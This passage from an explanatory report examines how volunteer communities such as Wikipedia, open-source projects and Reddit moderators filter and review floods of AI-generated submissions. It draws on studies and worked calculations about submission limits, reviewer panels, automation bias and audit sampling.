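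The trial clearly reduced the number of unsuitable articles. In its first two months, the period the research covers, administrators deleted fewer pages, mostly because fewer qualified for speedy deletion, the quick procedure for obvious cases. *ACTRIAL wrap-up* (Kudpung, 2018) reported that unsuitable pages increased again when the trial ended. A later article (Kudpung, 2018) reported that the number fell back to the trial level within minutes of the rule becoming permanent on 26 April. Kudpung is an administrator who had argued for the restriction, but it is hard to think of another cause that would have stopped and restarted on those dates.

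The effect on the total review load is less clear, because much of the work moved to the draft reviewers. They received 137 submissions a day, compared with the 53.9 expected from earlier years, according to *Research:Autoconfirmed article creation trial*, the detailed record of the study. Their queue grew, whereas it had shrunk on average in the same months of 2015 and 2016.

The patrollers reviewed fewer articles, roughly in proportion to the fall in new ones, and some stopped patrolling, so not all the time they gained went to clearing the backlog. The backlog shrank in the first weeks and then partly grew back. Most of the eventual reduction came from a special effort between mid-December and January. Volunteers are free to spend the time they save on something else, so a community that halves the number of incoming items can't assume each one will get twice the care.

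Newcomers seemed to cope well on average. About as many people registered as before, and about the same share of them made an edit. Of all new accounts, 3.3% were still editing in their fifth week, compared with 2.8% in the same period of earlier years, though Warncke-Wang couldn't tell whether the trial had caused the increase.

Among people who created drafts, the share fell from 5.2% to 4.6%, but this group now included people who would previously have created an article straight away. When Warncke-Wang adjusted for that, there was no significant change.

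The restriction didn't lead more people to earn the right to create articles. Before the trial, about 10% of new accounts that edited reached the threshold within 30 days, and the share stayed about the same. Many of those who wanted to write an article apparently used the draft queue instead, but only about 1.2% of pages that began as drafts became articles. This isn't an acceptance rate, because some drafts were presumably never submitted.

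Earlier Wikimedia research suggested a similar drawback, as steering newcomers towards drafts seemed to have substantially reduced the number of successful articles they wrote, presumably because of the review backlog (infoDOCKET, 2014). The encyclopedia's growth didn't slow significantly during the later trial, but it had already begun to slow months earlier, which makes a loss from the trial harder to detect. Before the trial, new accounts had created perhaps 50 to 100 articles a day that survived.

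Wikipedia's *Autoconfirmed article creation trial* records that 207 of the 233 editors who voted on the results supported making the restriction permanent. The newcomers whose drafts were waiting were probably not well represented in the vote.

### Caps on open pull requests

In June 2026, GitHub began letting maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) explains that someone who reaches the limit must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and draft pull requests don't count towards the limit. Since August, organisations have been able to set a limit for all their projects together, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

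A cap on each person's open pull requests limits how many can wait at the same time, so it becomes weaker as maintainers decide faster. Suppose a project allows two per person. If each decision takes ten days, one person can get at most 73 decisions a year. If maintainers close AI slop within six and a half hours, the median in the study by Raskin and colleagues, a persistent sender could open about seven pull requests a day. Senders can also make room by closing their own pull requests.

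The same study suggests that a limit would stop well under half of the slop. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 people, most of whom had sent only one. Even a rule allowing each person only one pull request ever in each project would have stopped at most 712, or 40%. The limit under discussion might do more against people who also had many open pull requests that nobody had labelled as slop.

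Still, a few people can take up a lot of a project's time. One person sent 52 of the pull requests in the study. If these went to many projects, per-project limits would hardly have mattered. GitHub is exploring ways to catch people who spread pull requests across projects like this, according to its *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

That article quotes maintainers who like the limits. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, said the limits had made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, said enthusiastic users had long sent many pull requests that needed nearly identical reviews, and that AI had made this worse. Limits seem well suited to this problem.

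GitHub chose these quotes to promote its own feature, and it gives no figures on review times, backlogs or the number of contributors who gave up. But Tindle's comment suggests that maintainers may avoid the queue altogether if they expect most pull requests to be worthless. A limit could bring them back even if it removes only a modest share of the worthless ones, and figures on volume would not show that benefit.

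### Vouching and working demonstrations

A project can also refuse all contributions from people nobody has recommended. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, describes a tool for this that the developer Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026. Existing contributors can vouch for someone in a comment, which allows that person to contribute, or "denounce" someone, which blocks them. Each project decides who may vouch for others and on what grounds.

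The tool Willison describes lets maintainers decide once whether to trust a person, instead of deciding again for every pull request. It makes joining harder for newcomers, because someone who knows nobody in the project can't show their ability by sending good code. They would first have to earn trust in some other way, perhaps by answering questions or describing a bug well. Maintainers also have some extra work, because they must decide whom to trust and reconsider if a trusted person starts sending slop. Willison's post explains how the tool works but reports no results.

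Security teams can also require a proof of concept, a working program that demonstrates the attack. If the program fails when run, the team might need ten minutes to reject a report that would otherwise have taken at least an hour and a half.

A working demonstration doesn't prove that a flaw is real, however. A program may crash because its author used the software wrongly, and someone still has to work that out. The requirement may also keep people from reporting a real flaw that they don't know how to exploit. It will become a weaker filter as AI tools get better at writing demonstrations.

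There don't seem to be any published figures on how much time such requirements save. A simple comparison of reports before and after a requirement takes effect could mislead if anything else changed at the same time, as when curl stopped paying for reports and moved to another platform.

### Wikipedia's rules against AI text

Communities can also leave submission open but reduce the work of rejecting bad items. In August 2025, the English Wikipedia added a reason for speedy deletion covering AI-generated pages that nobody has reviewed. Editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for about a week. Under the new rule, one editor can tag such a page and an administrator can delete it without discussion.

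As 404 Media reported when Wikipedia adopted the rule, the page must contain clear signs that nobody checked it, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references to works that don't exist. An administrator can verify a leftover remark in seconds, without checking every citation. Relying on such a remark is also fair to the writer, because anyone who had read the page carefully would have removed it.

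However, the criterion doesn't help with real sources that don't support the text, the most common fault Wiki Education found in AI-flagged articles. People who know the rule can also delete a chatbot's remarks without checking anything else.

A guideline from March 2026 goes further and bans the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text. The only exceptions are that editors may use a model to copyedit their own writing or to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

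Under the guideline, reviewers who can show that a model wrote a page no longer need to find an error in it or argue about whether it is good enough. But AI authorship can be hard to show, because a person's own text may sound like AI after a permitted copyedit, and even the best detectors are less reliable on text that AI has only rewritten or polished. Unless the writer admits using AI or leaves obvious traces, editors will probably still have to look for problems in the text, and perhaps in the same person's other edits.

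Raskin and colleagues mention that Codeberg, which hosts open-source projects, has also banned contributions generated by language models. Its maintainers have the same difficulty proving that a model generated a contribution. Such bans may mainly deter people who want to follow the rules, and those people were already less likely to send careless work.

### Judging the sender instead of the work

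Many of these filters judge who sent an item, and honest newcomers can look like spammers. Suppose a project receives 300 pull requests, 100 of them from new accounts. Of those 100, 40 are slop, compared with 20 of the other 200. If the project closes everything from new accounts, it gets rid of two-thirds of its slop and a third of its review work, but it also rejects 60 honest contributions, some of them from people who might have become maintainers.

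Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026) makes this objection. The article is labelled as AI-generated, but its main figures match those in the study by Raskin and colleagues on which it is based. It reports that maintainers cited the sender's profile as a reason for acting on 82 of the pull requests, and bots did so for 12. A bot in the Transformers project looked for new accounts and for people who had copied an unusually large number of projects within a day. According to the article, GitHub now lets maintainers exempt people from the limits if their account is old enough or they have had enough pull requests merged.

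Community Notes also favours established writers. When X notifies raters about notes, it gives priority to those by "top writers". These writers have a lifetime hit rate of at least 4% and at least ten more shown notes than rejected ones. Only 3.5% of the people who wrote notes in June qualified. Newcomers may therefore find it harder to get the ten ratings their notes need.

Filters that rely on style are a particular problem for people who write in a second language. Gilbert saw this on AskHistorians but gives no count. Wikipedia's exception for copyediting lets these writers get help with their grammar, but the result may look suspicious to a patroller. Rules based on account history can also exclude them. Warncke-Wang gives the example of an experienced editor from another Wikipedia who wants to translate one of their own articles into English and has to submit it as a draft.

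A project could instead check the work. By Pipeline Mag's count, maintainers in the slop study cited duplicates 76 times, insufficient testing or checking 67 times, failed builds 42 times and taking over someone else's issue 15 times. Anyone can check for these problems without knowing who sent the code. But they account for at most 200 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 11%. More would probably have failed if maintainers had checked every one for them, though somebody would have to do the checking or build a tool for it.

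How much a filter hinders newcomers depends on what it still lets them do. An honest newcomer rarely needs more than one or two open pull requests, so GitHub's limit should hardly affect them. Wikipedia's rule makes newcomers wait at least four days and make at least ten edits, or go through the draft queue. Vouching can keep them out entirely. The Community Notes rules are less strict for new AI writers, which may publish 10 notes a day and can raise that limit by writing good ones.

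Defenders of filters reply that unlimited submissions also harm newcomers, who wait longer and get curt rejections when reviewers are overworked. The Wikipedia records on reverted newcomers support part of this, as do the unexplained rejections in the two projects with the most labelled slop. But this evidence doesn't show that reviewers become more patient when fewer items arrive. They might instead spend less time reviewing, as Wikipedia's patrollers did.

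The article-creation trial comes closest to a direct test, and its results don't strongly support either side. Newcomers didn't leave in the large numbers that opponents of the restriction had feared. But those who wanted to write an article faced a growing queue of drafts, so the restriction eased the patrollers' workload without shortening the newcomers' wait. To help both groups, Wikipedia would have needed more people to review the drafts.

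## Supporting reviewers and checking their work

However well a community filters its submissions, people still have to judge the ones that get through. Second opinions and later checks can make those decisions more reliable, but most of them take time that overloaded volunteers lack.

### Two reviewers instead of one

Having two reviewers check each item independently doubles the review time but lets fewer bad items through. If each reviewer misses 30% of bad items and either can reject an item, a bad item gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time.

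The gain is much smaller if the reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose 20 of 100 bad items have a fault that nobody on the team can recognise, and each reviewer misses 10 of the other 80. Each still misses 30%. Both miss the same 20 and about one of the others, so 21% get past the pair. A second reviewer helps most if they know different things from the first.

The result also depends on how the team combines its votes. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good items and all of them err independently, the rates are:

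| Who decides | Bad items missed | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 5% |
| Two, either can reject | 9% | 10% |
| Two, both must reject | 51% | 0.3% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 0.7% |

A majority vote mostly protects people whose work is good. A community that worries more about misses should let either reviewer reject.

An overloaded team can catch fewer bad items if it reviews each item twice instead of once, because it has time to check only half as many. Suppose 1,000 items arrive, 100 of them bad, and the volunteers have time for 1,000 reviews. Reviewing every item once catches 70 bad items, while reviewing a random half twice catches about 46. Double review catches more than single review only if the team can pick a half that contains at least 77 of the bad items.

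### Choosing cases for a panel

Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built *Venire*, a system for Reddit moderators meant to pick the cases where more opinions would help, because moderators on the same team often disagree. In earlier audits, two moderators judging the same comment disagreed 23% of the time in one forum and 13% in another.

Venire's model learns from a forum's moderation log how each moderator tends to decide, then predicts how each would vote on a new case. It recommends a panel if it predicts a majority smaller than 70%. It can also suggest a panel when it predicts that at least 80% of the team would disagree with the decision a moderator has just entered. The case then stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted. Nobody sees the other votes before casting their own, which helps keep the opinions independent.

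Koshy and colleagues first simulated panels using about 16,000 comments that five people had each rated for toxicity. They had trained the model on about 81,000 other comments from the same collection. One randomly chosen rating served as the first moderator's decision. A panel added a second rating, and a third if the first two differed. The best strategy sent a case to a panel when the first decision differed from the majority rating the model predicted. With panels on just over 30% of cases, the final decisions matched the majority of the five raters about as often as with panels on every case.

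The second test was closer to real moderation. Crowdworkers applied a rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum, and the model was trained on only 3,280 comments. In this test, panels had to cover about 60% of cases to get the same benefit. That means at least 60 extra reviews per 100 cases, plus a third vote whenever the first two differ.

Sending the most divisive cases to panels barely improved consistency, because when opinion is almost evenly split, an extra moderator is almost as likely to side with the minority as with the majority. Panels help more when one moderator disagrees with an otherwise united team.

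These tests measured agreement with the majority, which is a sensible standard for judging rudeness but a poor one for checking facts, because three moderators can all trust the same invented citation.

Venire also has not been tested in a working forum. Six moderators tried it for about 20 minutes each in a practice queue, and all of them started panels when they were unsure. One said they would probably go with the model's prediction if they were unsure and the prediction seemed certain, which is how automation bias starts. In earlier interviews, moderators worried about the extra work and the delay, since few people still read a post after three days. One suggested letting panels reverse decisions afterwards instead of delaying them.

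### Softening hateful text

Moderators who check AI text often have to read abuse in the same queue. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, tested whether softening hateful comments makes the work easier to bear. They paid 80 people, 11 of whom had been moderators, to judge 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. Each of the four groups had 20 people and saw a different version:

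| Version of the comments | Accuracy | Hateful comments caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 62% | 18 minutes |
| Target of the hate hidden | 75% | 54% | 18 minutes |
| Offensive phrases made milder | 80% | 67% | 26 minutes |
| Both changes, original on request | 79% | 71% | 25 minutes |

The differences in accuracy and in the share of hateful comments caught were not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract mentions a slight improvement in the share caught. All four groups felt worse and more tired afterwards, and softening the text did not significantly change their mood or tiredness. Most people who rated the softened text still said it had protected their wellbeing.

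With 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, and a single session can't show effects on burnout. The evidence that reviewing took longer is clearer. If every item took 40% longer, a team's utilisation would rise from 0.8 to 1.12, which means it would have more work than time to do it. People also rated the softened comments as less hateful, which could matter in a forum where the choice between a warning and a ban depends on severity.

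The evidence for images is more encouraging. Park and colleagues cite research in which blurring images or turning them grey improved moderators' mood without making them less accurate.

### Three months of overseeing an AI tutor

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between statistics students and an AI learning assistant. As part of their job, each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also doubted that their comments changed anything.

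After two months, the researchers gave the tutors a new interface that let them filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other, save some for later, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had written.

Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, and several liked the sense of community that came from sharing conversations. All but one rated their sense of competence higher than before. But they still doubted that their work had much effect. They used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study didn't measure whether they caught more errors.

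A community could address that doubt with little effort by telling reviewers what happened after their decisions, for example that an author corrected the sources they had questioned. Letting volunteers choose their items may also keep them interested, but dull or difficult items might then wait longer for review. In the earlier grading workshops, Faas and colleagues found that people enjoyed concentrating on tests that were easy and pleasant to grade.

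The tutors also contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves, because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave, a problem no interface can fix. A forum that bans AI text has the same problem if its rule leaves unclear whether AI help with grammar is allowed.

### Breaks, rotation, training and handover

Based on research in other settings, Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between work with and without AI. There doesn't seem to be a trial of any of these measures with volunteer reviewers. The vigilance experiments give good reason to expect breaks to help with attention, but it is less clear whether looking at something pleasant during a break adds anything. Park and colleagues cite one study in which cheerful videos improved the mood of people labelling car accidents, and another in which cute images had no effect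 on people moderating abusive text.

A session limit can improve detection without reducing the number of reviews. The volunteer in the earlier example, who began to tire after 50 items, would catch about 7.7 of 10 bad items in one session of 100, but 9 in two sessions of 50 with a rest between them. However, half of the items would wait longer, and some volunteers who stopped at 50 wouldn't return for the rest. A dismissible reminder to take a break seems better than locking volunteers out.

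Rotation could also preserve skill if volunteers regularly check some items without AI. But rotation works badly if only one team member can judge medical claims.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training doesn't prevent automation bias, but it can fill specific gaps in knowledge, such as a rule the reviewer doesn't know. New moderators could judge old cases and then see the team's decision and reasons. Five of the six moderators who tried Venire found it helpful for learning an unfamiliar forum's rule. That is weak evidence, and newcomers who learn from predictions of past decisions may also learn the team's mistakes.

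A short handover note can save the next reviewer from starting again: "Sources 1 to 4 support the text. I couldn't get hold of source 5." Venire has a place for such notes. Some of the moderators surveyed by Bajpai and Chandrasekharan skip difficult items without leaving a note.

### AI help and the risk of copying it

AI can shorten a review by summarising an item or suggesting a verdict, but reviewers may then repeat its mistakes. Suppose a volunteer working alone catches 70% of bad items. With an AI tool, they reject every bad item it flags but, because they trust it too much, catch only 20% of those it misses. If the tool flags 80% of bad items, the volunteer catches 84% in total. If it flags only half, they catch 60%, fewer than they did alone. In this example, the tool helps only if it flags more than 62.5% of bad items. A community can't tell whether its tool catches enough without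 testing it on items with known faults.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made significantly more mistakes than people who saw none. Crowdworkers over-relied on the AI more than tutors did. Written reasoning from the AI increased over-reliance, but highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect. A tool that highlights the relevant sentence in a source may therefore be safer than one that gives written reasons for a verdict.

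AI advice can also stop people from admitting uncertainty. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", and their answers were more often wrong. Rewarding accuracy only partly corrected this. In a review team, items often reach someone who knows the answer because another reviewer said "I don't know".

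Automating checks is less risky when they need no judgement. Software can test whether a link opens or a library catalogue lists a book, leaving the volunteer to decide whether the source supports the text.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A community can also ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's answers immediately, and the other saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

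Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer overall and rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so some of the advice they rejected would have helped.

Earlier experiments, mostly with non-experts, had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one that found a marginal improvement in accuracy, one that found no difference, and one in which people followed less of the AI's wrong advice.

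Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's answer probably protects people least when they lack the skill to judge. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people first answered questions themselves. When the AI then gave a different answer, they adopted it in 82% of cases where they had been least confident and 36% where they had been most confident. This was an exploratory analysis of 206 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

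A community could ask reviewers for their own judgement first only where a mistake would do serious harm. It could also send every disagreement between a reviewer and the AI to a second person. The radiologists' results suggest that this referral should be automatic.

### Planted errors

A community can find out what reviewers miss by planting items with known errors in the queue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a miss with a break, a change of task or more training. A single miss is weak evidence, though, because even a reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses one in five.

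The planted errors should resemble the ones reviewers currently miss. Catching an obvious chatbot remark is weak evidence that a volunteer would notice a real source that doesn't support the text. Planting many errors makes bad items more common, so reviewers may do better than they normally would because of the prevalence effect. In a forum that reviews output after release, the team should show planted items only to moderators, so that members don't read false claims.

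### Rechecking a sample of approvals

A second person can also recheck a random sample of approved items without seeing the first reviewer's notes. This requires no made-up material and measures the real errors that get through. The sample has to be random because checking only items that drew complaints would miss those whose errors nobody noticed.

A small sample can contain no errors even when some approvals are wrong. If a share p of all approvals is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 60 checks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence level.

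An error rate of 5% among approvals can mean that reviewers miss almost half of the bad items. If 100 of 1,000 items are bad, and reviewers approve all 900 good ones and 47 of the bad ones, only about 5% of the approvals are wrong. The second reviewer may miss errors too. If they overlook 30% of them, finding no errors in 60 checked approvals is compatible with a true error rate of about 7%.

Sixty checks take 4 hours at 4 minutes each. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% requires 300 checks, which take 20 hours. A small team could do 15 checks a week and combine a month's results, though it would learn about problems later.

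### Goodwill and public figures

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that others could later use the data to judge performance. Volunteers who resent this can leave, and a test that drives away a good reviewer probably does more harm than the errors it finds. Planted items also use up volunteers' unpaid time on invented problems.

But moderators don't always see a second review as a sign of distrust. One moderator whom Koshy and colleagues interviewed described panel review as a safety net for new moderators, who could act more confidently if someone would catch their mistakes. Communities can keep checks supportive by agreeing on the tests beforehand, publishing only team-wide results and showing each volunteer their own results privately.

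A community can also publish how many items are waiting, how old the oldest is and how many went live without review. Members then know how much checking to expect, and the team has evidence when it asks for help. But spammers could use live figures to see when the team is furthest behind, so a weekly summary is safer. Volunteers may also rush approvals to shrink the backlog. Publishing the error rate from the random sample with the other figures would make rushed approvals harder to hide.

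### Who should pay for review

The strongest reason to pay volunteers is that some people can't afford to work for free, and others could spend more time reviewing carefully if they were paid. The estimate that Reddit moderators' work was worth $3.4 million in 2020 implies a rate of about $20 an hour. At that rate, the 840,000 hours that raters may have spent on Community Notes in seven months would have cost about $17 million. A large company could afford that, but a forum run by hobbyists could not.

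Payment can also attract people who care mainly about the money, as Stenberg feared with curl's payments for security reports. Paying per item would reward hurried approvals. Paying some volunteers but not others may cause resentment, and whoever pays may expect a say in decisions. A fixed payment for a few coordinators would avoid the incentive to rush, but not the other problems.

The case for paid staff is strongest for material such as gore and threats, which volunteers often never agreed to see. An employer can limit exposure and pay for counselling. But a salary alone doesn't prevent harm, and Park and colleagues cite findings of burnout and post-traumatic stress among moderators. Staff may also misread a community's jokes or slang, so volunteers should probably keep reviewing ordinary cases.

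Platforms have good reason to fund this work because they benefit from it and control much of what makes it necessary, including ranking and bot access. They can pay for better tools or for staff who respond to organised attacks, as Reddit's staff did for AskHistorians. But a community that depends on a platform's money may find it harder to resist a policy change the way Stack Exchange's moderators did in 2023. A written agreement that leaves content decisions to the volunteers would reduce this risk.

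### A rule for when the queue is too long

A community should decide in advance what to do with items that nobody has time to review. It can hold them back, publish them with a warning or return them to their authors. Without a rule, tired volunteers have to decide item by item, and approving is often the easiest option.

A forum about wild food might have six volunteers who each give two and a half hours a week. At 5 minutes per review, they can do 180 reviews a week. In a normal week, 120 posts arrive, 30 of which claim that a plant or mushroom is safe to eat. Two people check each of those 30 and one person checks each of the other 90, for a total of 150 reviews.

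One autumn week, 260 posts arrive, many of them apparently written by AI. Sixty include a claim that something is safe to eat, 80 are other posts by newcomers, and 120 are other posts by established members. Checking them all in the usual way would take 320 reviews. In their normal hours, the volunteers would have less than 3 minutes for each review.

The forum has published this rule in advance:

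1. The rule takes effect when the waiting posts need more than 90 reviews, half a week's work, and ends when they need fewer than 30.
2. Posts that say something is safe to eat stay hidden until two people have checked them.
3. Other posts by established members appear immediately, labelled "No moderator has checked this post."
4. Other posts by newcomers wait for one reviewer. After 14 days without one, they go back to their authors with an explanation and an invitation to resubmit.
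5. Nobody has to work extra hours, and the forum publishes the number of posts in each group every week.

The 60 safety claims take 120 reviews, which leaves 60 for the newcomers' posts. The other 20 newcomers wait until the following week. If 5% of the established members' posts are bad, six bad posts stay up under the warning label until a reader reports them or a moderator has time to check them.

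The rule is unfair to newcomers with good posts, who have to wait while careless regulars publish immediately. The forum could instead publish every post that isn't about safety with a label, but then the suspected AI posts would go live too. Under either version, a claim that a mushroom is edible would not be published just because the moderators ran out of time.
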